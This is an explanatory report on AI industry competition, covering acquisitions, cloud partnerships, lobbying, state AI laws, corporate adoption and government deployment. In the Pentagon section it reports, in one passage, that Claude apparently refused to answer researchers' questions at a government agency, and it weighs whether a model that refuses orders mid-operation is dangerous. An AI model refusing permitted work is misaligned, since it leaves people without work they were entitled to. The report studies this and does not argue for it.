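The evidence on access to data comes mainly from leaked Facebook documents. One manager proposed sorting app developers into three groups (existing competitors, possible future competitors, and companies whose business suited Facebook's) and restricting each group's access to user data accordingly. Facebook cut off a messaging start-up, MessageMe, once it grew large enough to look like a competitor. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to a colleague on the day Facebook bought Instagram in 2012: "The thing about startups though is you can often acquire them."

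Lemley and Wansley argue that such acquisitions harm innovation even when the large company means to use what it buys. The start-up's engineers now report to managers who want to protect existing products, and the value of their shares no longer depends on their own project. Customers get a slightly better version of something the company already sells, but lose the product that might have replaced it. Some acquisitions do help. In the 1990s Cisco, which made networking equipment, let start-ups try out competing ideas, then bought the winners and got their products to customers faster than the start-ups could have alone.

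Lemley and Wansley acknowledge that a company with no wish to suppress competition would also invest in start-ups, guard its data, lobby and make acquisitions. This makes their theory hard to disprove, because almost any dealings between a large company and a start-up can count as evidence for it. What happened to the start-ups afterwards is more informative.

"Coopting Disruption" calls AI "the clearest case of cooption" and gives DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014 for $650 million, as an example. DeepMind's founders had asked Google not to use the technology for military purposes and to have an independent board oversee it, but the board met only once. The founders tried to leave Google in 2017, but stayed after it gave them higher salaries and more stock. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

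DeepMind's research fared better than its safeguards. In early 2024, Lemley and Wansley wondered whether Google would keep funding AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, or move the researchers to its search engine. Google DeepMind released a new version of AlphaFold that May, and two of its scientists shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### What the cloud deals gave each side

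OpenAI and Anthropic stayed independent but needed enormous amounts of computing power. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power and also build their own AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, demanded internal documents from all five companies. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the companies' contracts and lists the sums that had been made public.

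| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The FTC's staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that spends some of the money on the investor's cloud. If the company invests $4 billion and the developer promises to spend $3 billion of it this way, the investor gets $3 billion back as sales and keeps its whole stake. It still has to pay for the chips and electricity, but it can rent the equipment to somebody else if the developer fails. One of the cloud companies made this calculation in its internal documents.

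The developers got discounted computing power and help from the cloud companies' engineers. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. In return, the cloud companies received shares, part of the developers' revenue and a lot of information. One cloud company saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue. One planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on without it.

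The contracts gave the investors less formal control. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. However, at least one investor received advance notice of important decisions, and at least one developer couldn't release a new model itself before it was available on its partner's cloud. Such a clause can delay a release if the cloud company isn't ready, but it also means that any undetected flaw in the model reaches the cloud's business customers on the first day.

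The FTC's staff didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the companies' documents run only to September 2024. The commissioners disagreed about how worrying the deals were. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said they could lock in start-ups and deprive others of what they need. Ferguson dissented in part and emphasised AI's promise for innovation and growth (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

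### Hiring the staff without buying the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of his colleagues from Inflection, a start-up that had raised $1.3 billion less than a year earlier. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Inflection continued to exist, but it had lost most of the people who made it valuable. That August, Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI for a reported $2.7 billion.

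The deals soon got bigger. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive to run Meta's AI research. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to license technology from a competitor, Groq, and hire its leaders, reportedly for $20 billion. Competition authorities can find such deals harder to review than full acquisitions, because the buyer doesn't take over the company. Britain's authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but allowed it.

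In 2025, OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, which made a programming tool, for about $3 billion. The deal collapsed, reportedly in part because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed the technology for about $2.4 billion. OpenAI completed other purchases, including io, a hardware start-up founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares.

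Outright purchases can also fail for political reasons. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, a Singapore-based company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, for a reported $2 billion or more. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the deal.

Inflection and Character.AI fit Lemley and Wansley's theory well, since both might have become serious competitors but didn't. But their engineers mostly went on building AI, at companies with more computing power and far more users. The deals reduced the number of independent competitors without obviously slowing the technology down.

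### Co-option without control

In January 2024 Lemley and Wansley wrote that Microsoft had "essentially locked up control of OpenAI". Microsoft had shown its influence in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI's founders had put this non-profit board in charge so that commercial pressure wouldn't compromise safety. Altman announced that he would lead a new laboratory at Microsoft, and more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him. He returned to OpenAI within days, with a new board that kept only one of the previous members.

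This is evidence that a large backer can weaken a safeguard, since the employees' threat was credible only because Microsoft could hire them all. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft made OpenAI less safe, because the board's statement didn't mention safety and many of the employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale.

Microsoft's control over OpenAI didn't last. In February 2026 OpenAI made a $50 billion agreement with Amazon, and Microsoft reportedly considered suing over it, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusivity today*. In a leaked memo, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called the Microsoft partnership fundamental to OpenAI's success but complained that it had limited the company's ability to reach business customers. That April the two companies changed their contract. According to Microsoft, it keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until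 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

Microsoft made about $10 billion in a single quarter from its agreements with OpenAI, a company it doesn't control. That was nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Pejic gives the same figure for OpenAI's entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft publishes few details of where the $10 billion comes from, but OpenAI probably paid much of it with investors' money. OpenAI has also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

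Microsoft also hedged by buying a stake in Anthropic, which brought it a gain of $3.2 billion in the quarter it reported in July 2026, and it now relies on a mix of its own and other companies' models, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026).

Co-option has therefore let the giants profit from the two most important start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, without controlling them. Lemley and Wansley expected it to make AI less disruptive, because the giants would steer start-ups towards products that protected the giants' own. Instead, the giants helped fund products that compete with Google's search engine and Microsoft's office software. A defender of the theory could fairly reply that OpenAI and Anthropic are the exceptions, and that they still depend on their competitors for computing power.

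For deployment, how large technology companies profit may matter more than who has control. A cloud company earns more when developers train larger models and when more people use them, so it has a reason to want AI to spread quickly whichever developer is ahead. A developer that has promised to buy billions of dollars of computing needs customers to pay for it, which puts it under pressure even if the cloud company never asks anyone to skip a test.

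### Regulatory capture, and the opposite danger

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry takes the rules meant to restrain it and shapes them to its own advantage. Lemley and Wansley point out that rules can favour established companies even when officials write them in good faith. A rule written around today's products may shut out companies with different designs. Compliance costs also hurt small companies most, as they did with GM crops. If complying costs $2 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue loses a fifth of it, while a company with $100 billion in revenue loses 0.002%.

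People who think incumbents use regulation to keep out newcomers are suspicious when large companies ask for it. Facebook did so in newspaper advertisements from 2019, and Sam Altman of OpenAI did so before Congress in 2023, when he suggested a government agency to license the most powerful models. But Altman's later conduct doesn't fit the theory very well. In 2025, when OpenAI had a much larger business to protect from newcomers, he told senators that requiring official approval before release would be "disastrous". Monsanto also lost interest in strict rules after asking for them.

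In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with moral motives and people with financial motives can support the same law. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because legal shops had to close. In AI, researchers worried about catastrophe would be the Baptists, and a developer that expects a safety law to hurt its competitors more than itself would be a bootlegger.

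The opposite danger is that the industry becomes strong enough to prevent useful rules. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers and the industry. Policymakers learn what harm a technology does mostly by watching people use it, so they have reason to let the industry grow before they regulate it. But growth also gives the industry political power. For example, if officials need five years to find out which rules work, and the industry needs only three to become strong enough to block them, officials will learn what to do too late.

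In this account, an industry's power depends on its wealth, how many voters work in it or supply it, where those voters live, and how much the public likes it. Callander therefore suggests separating the richest parts of the industry from those with many jobs and popular products. Legislators could also put one agency in charge early, before companies can seek out a friendly one.

In a separate 2024 working paper, Callander and Hongyi Li find that policymakers have difficulty getting companies to reveal what they already know about the harm their products might do, and that more market competition makes this harder. Yet Callander hopes that political divisions within the industry would help, because companies that lobby against one another have reason to give policymakers information.

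Callander outlines an argument but provides no data, and the argument doesn't account for the opponents an industry gains as it grows. For example, robotaxi companies had more money in 2026 than in 2023, but they also faced better organised drivers.

### State laws and campaign money

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a demanding AI safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by following federal or European ones.

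SB 53 is a poor example of a barrier to entry, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. There is more reason to worry that it is too lenient. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes, at the rate Pejic gives for the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act became weaker before it was signed. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI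 and Anthropic expressed support for the result. This looks more like Callander's race than bootlegging, since the industry's influence removed the provision that most directly addressed unsafe deployment.

In spring 2026, OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from liability if their models contributed to a disaster, such as one that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. To qualify, a developer had to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

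AI companies also back opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Meta set up its own funds. The industry is divided roughly as Callander hoped, although the side against regulation started with far more money.

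Anthropic may well gain from the laws it supports. It already published safety policies before California required them, so complying with SB 53 cost it little, and a reputation for caution helps it sell to businesses. But a company's support for a safety rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. A careful developer also has a legitimate commercial reason to want rules, because a law that binds all its competitors reduces the risk of losing business to less careful ones.

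The content of a rule is a better guide to its likely effect than the list of its supporters. California's law and the Illinois bill each had a leading developer's support, and both relied on published safety reports. California requires the reports, and a developer can still be sued if its model causes a disaster. In Illinois, the reports would have helped protect the developer from such a lawsuit, weakening one of its main financial reasons to be careful.

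## How quickly have established companies adopted AI, and with what care?

Survey estimates of the share of companies using AI range from 18% to 89%. The lower estimates come from surveys that count all businesses equally, while the higher ones come mostly from surveys of executives and large organisations. Few of the companies that use AI have rebuilt important work around it.

### Why estimates of AI use differ so much

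The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in early May 2026. The rate was 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% for those with four or fewer. It was about 40% in the information industry, 34% in finance and insurance, and 14% in retail.

In November 2025, the Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in any business function. Under the old wording, a bakery that only used a chatbot to write advertisements could truthfully say no. EIG, an American think tank, reports that 10% of businesses used AI in September under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. Most of that increase comes from the change in wording. Under the new question, use stayed between 17% and 20% from December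 to May.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with a survey of business executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. At the end of 2025, the Census figure was 18% of firms, while the executives' answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. The first figure is a share of firms and the second is a share of workers. If one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and 99 firms with ten employees each do not, then 1% of the firms use AI, but about half of the workers are at a firm that does.

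Allen thinks such differences in sampling and weighting are probably the main reason for the gap. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment and gets only 32%, so weighting alone closes less than a quarter of the gap. Allen's other explanations may therefore matter more. Census respondents may think the question covers only substantial use, while executives may know more about what their firms do and may feel pressure to say they use AI.

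The highest figure comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in May and June, in which 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Among organisations using AI, 44% were scaling it across the business, up from 38% a year earlier. Large companies were moving faster with agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. The share scaling them rose from 27% to 40% at organisations with revenue above $1 billion but stayed at 22% at smaller ones.

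Financial results have been slower to appear. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* cites a separate survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of firms used AI but 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over three years.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* used a language model to score companies' annual reports from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked the method by hand. The share scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. Another 18% got the lowest score because they didn't mention AI, or mentioned it only as a risk or as something their industry was doing. About two-thirds of the companies that scored 5 were technology companies. No bank got a 5, and 85% got a 3, the pilot stage on the study's scale.

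"Pilot" is a misleading name for some of these uses. The payments company Fiserv got a 3 for using AI in customer service and fraud prevention because it didn't emphasise the financial results. The 21% therefore probably understates how widely AI is used outside the technology industry. A fraud system that wrongly blocks a customer's card also does the same harm whether or not the annual report mentions profits.

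All these sources sort companies by size or industry, so they can't show whether incumbents adopt AI before entrants do. Large firms are ahead of small ones, but Allen cites research showing that young firms are active users too.

### What companies gain by exaggerating

Companies have good reason to exaggerate their use of AI. When the shoe company Allbirds announced that it would rename itself NewBird AI, its share price rose by more than 600%. The penalties for false claims have been small by comparison. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay American regulators a total of $400,000 over such claims. The S&P 500 study relies on annual reports because the law forbids materially false statements in them, but a company can still legally describe a modest project in enthusiastic terms.

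Executives may also believe their own exaggerations. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. A year later, only 14% said it had.

Exaggerated claims about AI adoption could contribute to a race, because companies respond to what their competitors appear to be doing. A bank may hurry to match a rival's "AI transformation" when the rival has only run a few trials.

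### The case for waiting

To illustrate Tewari's model of deploying, piloting or waiting, suppose an insurer can install a system for £16 million that would save it £10 million this year. There is a 50% chance that next year's AI will be much better; otherwise it will be no better. A system installed now would capture only a fifth of any improvement, because the insurer would have built it around today's models.

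Alternatively, the insurer can spend £2 million on a pilot. This saves nothing now, but its staff learn enough to get 40% more out of any system it installs next year. Whether it runs a pilot or waits, the insurer installs a system next year only if that system would pay for itself. The table gives the expected gain over the two years, in millions of pounds.

| Choice today | If better AI would be twice as good | If better AI would be three times as good |
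|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 5 | 6 |
| Run a pilot | 4 | 11 |
| Wait | 2 | 7 |

The insurer should deploy now if AI progress is slower, but a pilot is much better if progress is faster. If the new AI is three times as good, the trained staff can save £42 million with it, or £26 million after paying for the system. There is a 50% chance of this, so the pilot is worth £13 million minus its £2 million cost, or £11 million. The system installed today gains little from this progress because it is hard to upgrade. If it could gain four-fifths of the improvement, deploying now would be worth £12 million, slightly more than the pilot.

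Greater uncertainty also favours pilots and waiting, even if average progress stays the same, because the insurer can install a system if the outcome is good and install nothing if it is bad.

Tewari mostly leaves out competition, but notes that a firm may lose customers by delaying. If the insurer would lose more than £5 million by waiting, it should deploy immediately, even with faster progress. Competition could therefore lead a cautious company to deploy hastily.

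The model includes only the firm's own profit. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* also describes work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on technologies that might cause a disaster. They conclude that society should adopt such a technology gradually, because each sector's experience shows the others how dangerous it is. If the damage could be large, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. A company that would bear only part of the damage has less reason to adopt gradually.

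Many companies use AI only in limited ways. This fits Tewari's model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies find AI hard to use well.

### Doubling output at a software company

The best evidence about how carefully companies use AI day to day comes from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company accepts them).

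*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in ten months. Developers don't seem to have inflated this count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61.

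AI probably caused only part of this increase. The main estimate is a gain of 46%, based on comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI and allowing for changes among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Two other methods give average gains below 20% that could be due to chance. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, so most companies would probably gain less.

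The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so reviewers couldn't keep up. The company increasingly relied on AI to review code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to roughly 99. People still reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but often approved them without comment.

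The company rarely had to reverse a change, and the share it reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. But a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and He and colleagues had no data on serious incidents. The company clearly cut back a check it had previously expected, though it put another in its place. Whether this made its software less safe depends on how well AI reviewers find faults, which researchers are only beginning to test.

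The pressure in this case came from a target set by the company's own management. He et al. don't report whether a competitor prompted the target. Such targets are becoming common. Shopify made using AI effectively a basic expectation of its staff, and Coinbase fired engineers who didn't adopt it.

### Three failures at established companies

In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the recent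 AI race can't explain the mistake.

In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte had to correct a report it wrote for the Australian government under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte replaced the report in October, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte was plainly careless, since checking the references would have been easy and is normal practice.

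In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime to deal with them. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. It had misjudged how much work the system could take over, but there is no sign that the system endangered customers.

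No public account of these cases shows that fear of a competitor drove the decision. Saving labour is enough to explain the bank's decision and probably explains the other two.

These failures cost little, but they may not be typical. They became public because a customer, an academic and a union each had a reason to complain. Many other mistakes probably never become public. According to CX Today's *McKinsey’s State Of AI*, 51% of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey reported at least one bad consequence from using AI, and 30% reported inaccuracy.

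### How customers' spending reaches AI developers

Even a careful customer can help fund the AI race. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At those rates, annual spending at a company with 500 developers would rise from about $250,000 to more than $5 million. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and can spend that money on computing power for its next model. Fast-growing sales also help it raise more from investors.

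AI developers therefore don't need every company to adopt AI deeply. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the industry's investment. Demand is also likely to keep growing. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, but 60% expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year.

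Business customers can switch quickly to a better product. The software company was using Cursor, an AI programming tool, in February 2025. It began using Claude Code that summer and had dropped Cursor by February 2026. A developer that releases a good model six months late could lose a customer like this one.

It is harder to show that each new release brings in more money. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but AI use was already climbing steeply. He and colleagues also tested an invented release date in August 2025 and found an effect on output as large as those of the real releases.

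Tewari's advice to build systems that are easy to upgrade may strengthen this pressure. Such systems keep customers from being stuck with an old model, but they also make it easier to switch to whichever developer releases a better one first. Customers could also switch to punish a developer for a careless release, if they notice the problem. A company that judges AI mainly by the number of pull requests may not notice until something goes badly wrong.

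## Have governments acted as a brake on AI or as early adopters?

So far, the American and Chinese governments have done more to speed up the use of AI than to slow it. The EU has the strongest legal powers over the most capable models, but it has postponed many of its other AI rules. Governments buy AI, as companies do, but they also regulate the companies that sell it and compete with other governments to have the best. These roles conflict because a regulator wants time to test a system, while a general who expects an enemy to have it soon wants it immediately.

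### The Pentagon's thirty-day target

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to its three million staff, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The next month Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo for an "AI-first" military. He told officials to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and to make this a main criterion when buying AI (Department of War, 2026).

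Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (how reliably a model does what people intend). He ordered officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, which could mean faster tests or fewer of them. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. Officials must report how quickly they deploy AI, and future funding depends mainly on how much staff use a system and how it affects their missions. None of these measures counts errors directly, though a tool that keeps failing should score badly on mission effect.

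The memo sets no minimum test that a model must pass before staff use it, but other rules still require testing for some weapons. By law, a major weapon must go through realistic operational tests before full production, and the board can't waive that requirement. A 2023 Pentagon directive also requires thorough testing and senior approval of autonomous weapons, but the board may be able to waive parts of it because it is only department policy.

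Hegseth also told programme managers to build systems with parts they can easily replace. In Tewari's model, this is what makes immediate deployment better than a pilot. But a month is very little time to find flaws that the developer missed. Such flaws matter less in a system that drafts emails than in one that chooses targets, and the 30-day goal applies equally to both.

The strategy is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, because Hegseth calls military AI a race and gives this as his reason for accepting more risk. But he doesn't name a specific deployment by an adversary that the Pentagon is responding to.

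### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop these limits. On 3 March, Hegseth used two laws to bar its products from the department's contracts as a supply chain risk.

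Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal court in California struck down the first, finding that the law didn't allow the ban and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the law at issue without intending harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use.

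In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

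The Pentagon's argument is serious because a model that refuses an order during an operation could get people killed, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide how the military uses its tools. But the ban shows other developers that they can lose a very large customer by keeping a limit on use. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

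The dispute is a poor example of a government skipping tests, because the two sides disagreed about what the military was allowed to do with Claude rather than whether it worked. The ban also slowed the Pentagon's own adoption. The military was already using Claude on classified systems, and the Pentagon then set a deadline of 30 September to end all work involving Anthropic (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)).

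### Civilian agencies and China's "AI Plus" plan

American civilian agencies have stricter instructions than the military. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to adopt AI quickly, but set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects on the public. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system and give people a way to appeal. If it can't comply, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Price gave agencies little reason to wait, since OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's access for $1 in August 2025.

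China's State Council, its cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. Its targets are for the "penetration rate" of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it doesn't specify how to measure this. The plan covers industry, consumer goods, public services and government itself. Officials must also guard against false and discriminatory output, but the plan sets no numbers or dates for this and doesn't require any particular test. Local officials who want to please Beijing therefore have a clearer reason to install AI than to check it.

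China requires tests under separate rules. Since 2023, a company has needed a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. A 2024 standard for these assessments calls for at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. No American federal rule requires anything similar before a chatbot goes on sale. The Chinese tests mostly cover political and other forbidden content, so a model could pass them and still give a nurse the wrong drug dose. The 2023 rules also don't cover a factory or ministry that only uses AI internally.

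### Does rivalry make governments drop safeguards?

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that when countries compete by deregulating AI, every country ends up less safe. Since 2022, politicians and AI companies have often claimed that speed matters more to national security than any risk that regulation could reduce. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". It depends on the assumptions that a lead in AI will last, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that a country which gets ahead without safeguards will be safer.

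Suppose two rival governments must each decide whether to keep their safeguards. If either drops them, each country loses 4 from the resulting accidents and misuse, because the harm crosses borders. If only one drops them, it also gains a lead worth 6, and the other loses a further 6. The table shows the first government's result.

| First government | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
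|---|---|---|
| Keeps safeguards | 0 | −10 |
| Drops safeguards | 2 | −8 |

Each government does better by dropping its safeguards, whatever the other does, so both drop them and each loses 8, when each could have had 0. But if a rival would soon catch up and a lead is worth only 3, each does better by keeping its safeguards. It gets 0 instead of −1 if the other keeps them too, and −7 instead of −8 if the other drops them. Two governments that overestimate how long a lead will last could therefore end up in a race even though each would do better by keeping its safeguards.

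Abiri thinks leads in AI don't last long, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures compare test scores, which are a weaker guide to who can run AI on a large scale. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, although he was defending American limits on chip sales at the time.

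The main reply to Abiri is that falling behind is itself a security risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. Bessent argues that staying ahead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The risk of falling behind is a good reason for a government to want capable AI, but a weaker reason to leave it untested, because an untested system may fail when the army uses it in war.

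Companies can also use rivalry between countries as an excuse. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says technology companies have used the supposed race with China to resist privacy and competition laws since the mid-2010s, and that the same argument has more recently helped them get government support.

Abiri's account fits Washington best. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country needed the ban to beat China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.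 An executive order can't repeal a state law, though, and New York's governor signed an AI law, the RAISE Act, about a week later.

China relaxed its 2023 rules on generative AI in the final version, which no longer required every service to get a licence but kept the security assessments. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about the government's motives is circumstantial.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties will apply from August 2028. Companies will have to manage the risks, keep records and show that they comply before selling the product. Officials postponed the duties because they wanted to help European companies compete, and because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. Until the duties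 apply, companies can sell these systems without the new checks, although older laws on discrimination and product safety still apply.

### What governments can compel

Four measures since August 2026 could slow AI developers down, but only two of them have any legal force.

| Measure | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Documents, access for testing, changes to a model or its withdrawal from the EU | Developers don't need approval before release |
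| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Documents and testimony | The FTC needs a settlement or a legal case to change what a company does |
| White House accord | Nothing | Companies take part voluntarily |
| US–China dialogue | Nothing | It depends on both governments' goodwill |

The EU's powers are the strongest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law. A developer could still release a model elsewhere first and bring it to Europe later.

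In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, as it did with DoNotPay's untested "robot lawyer", but it usually does so after a product is on sale.

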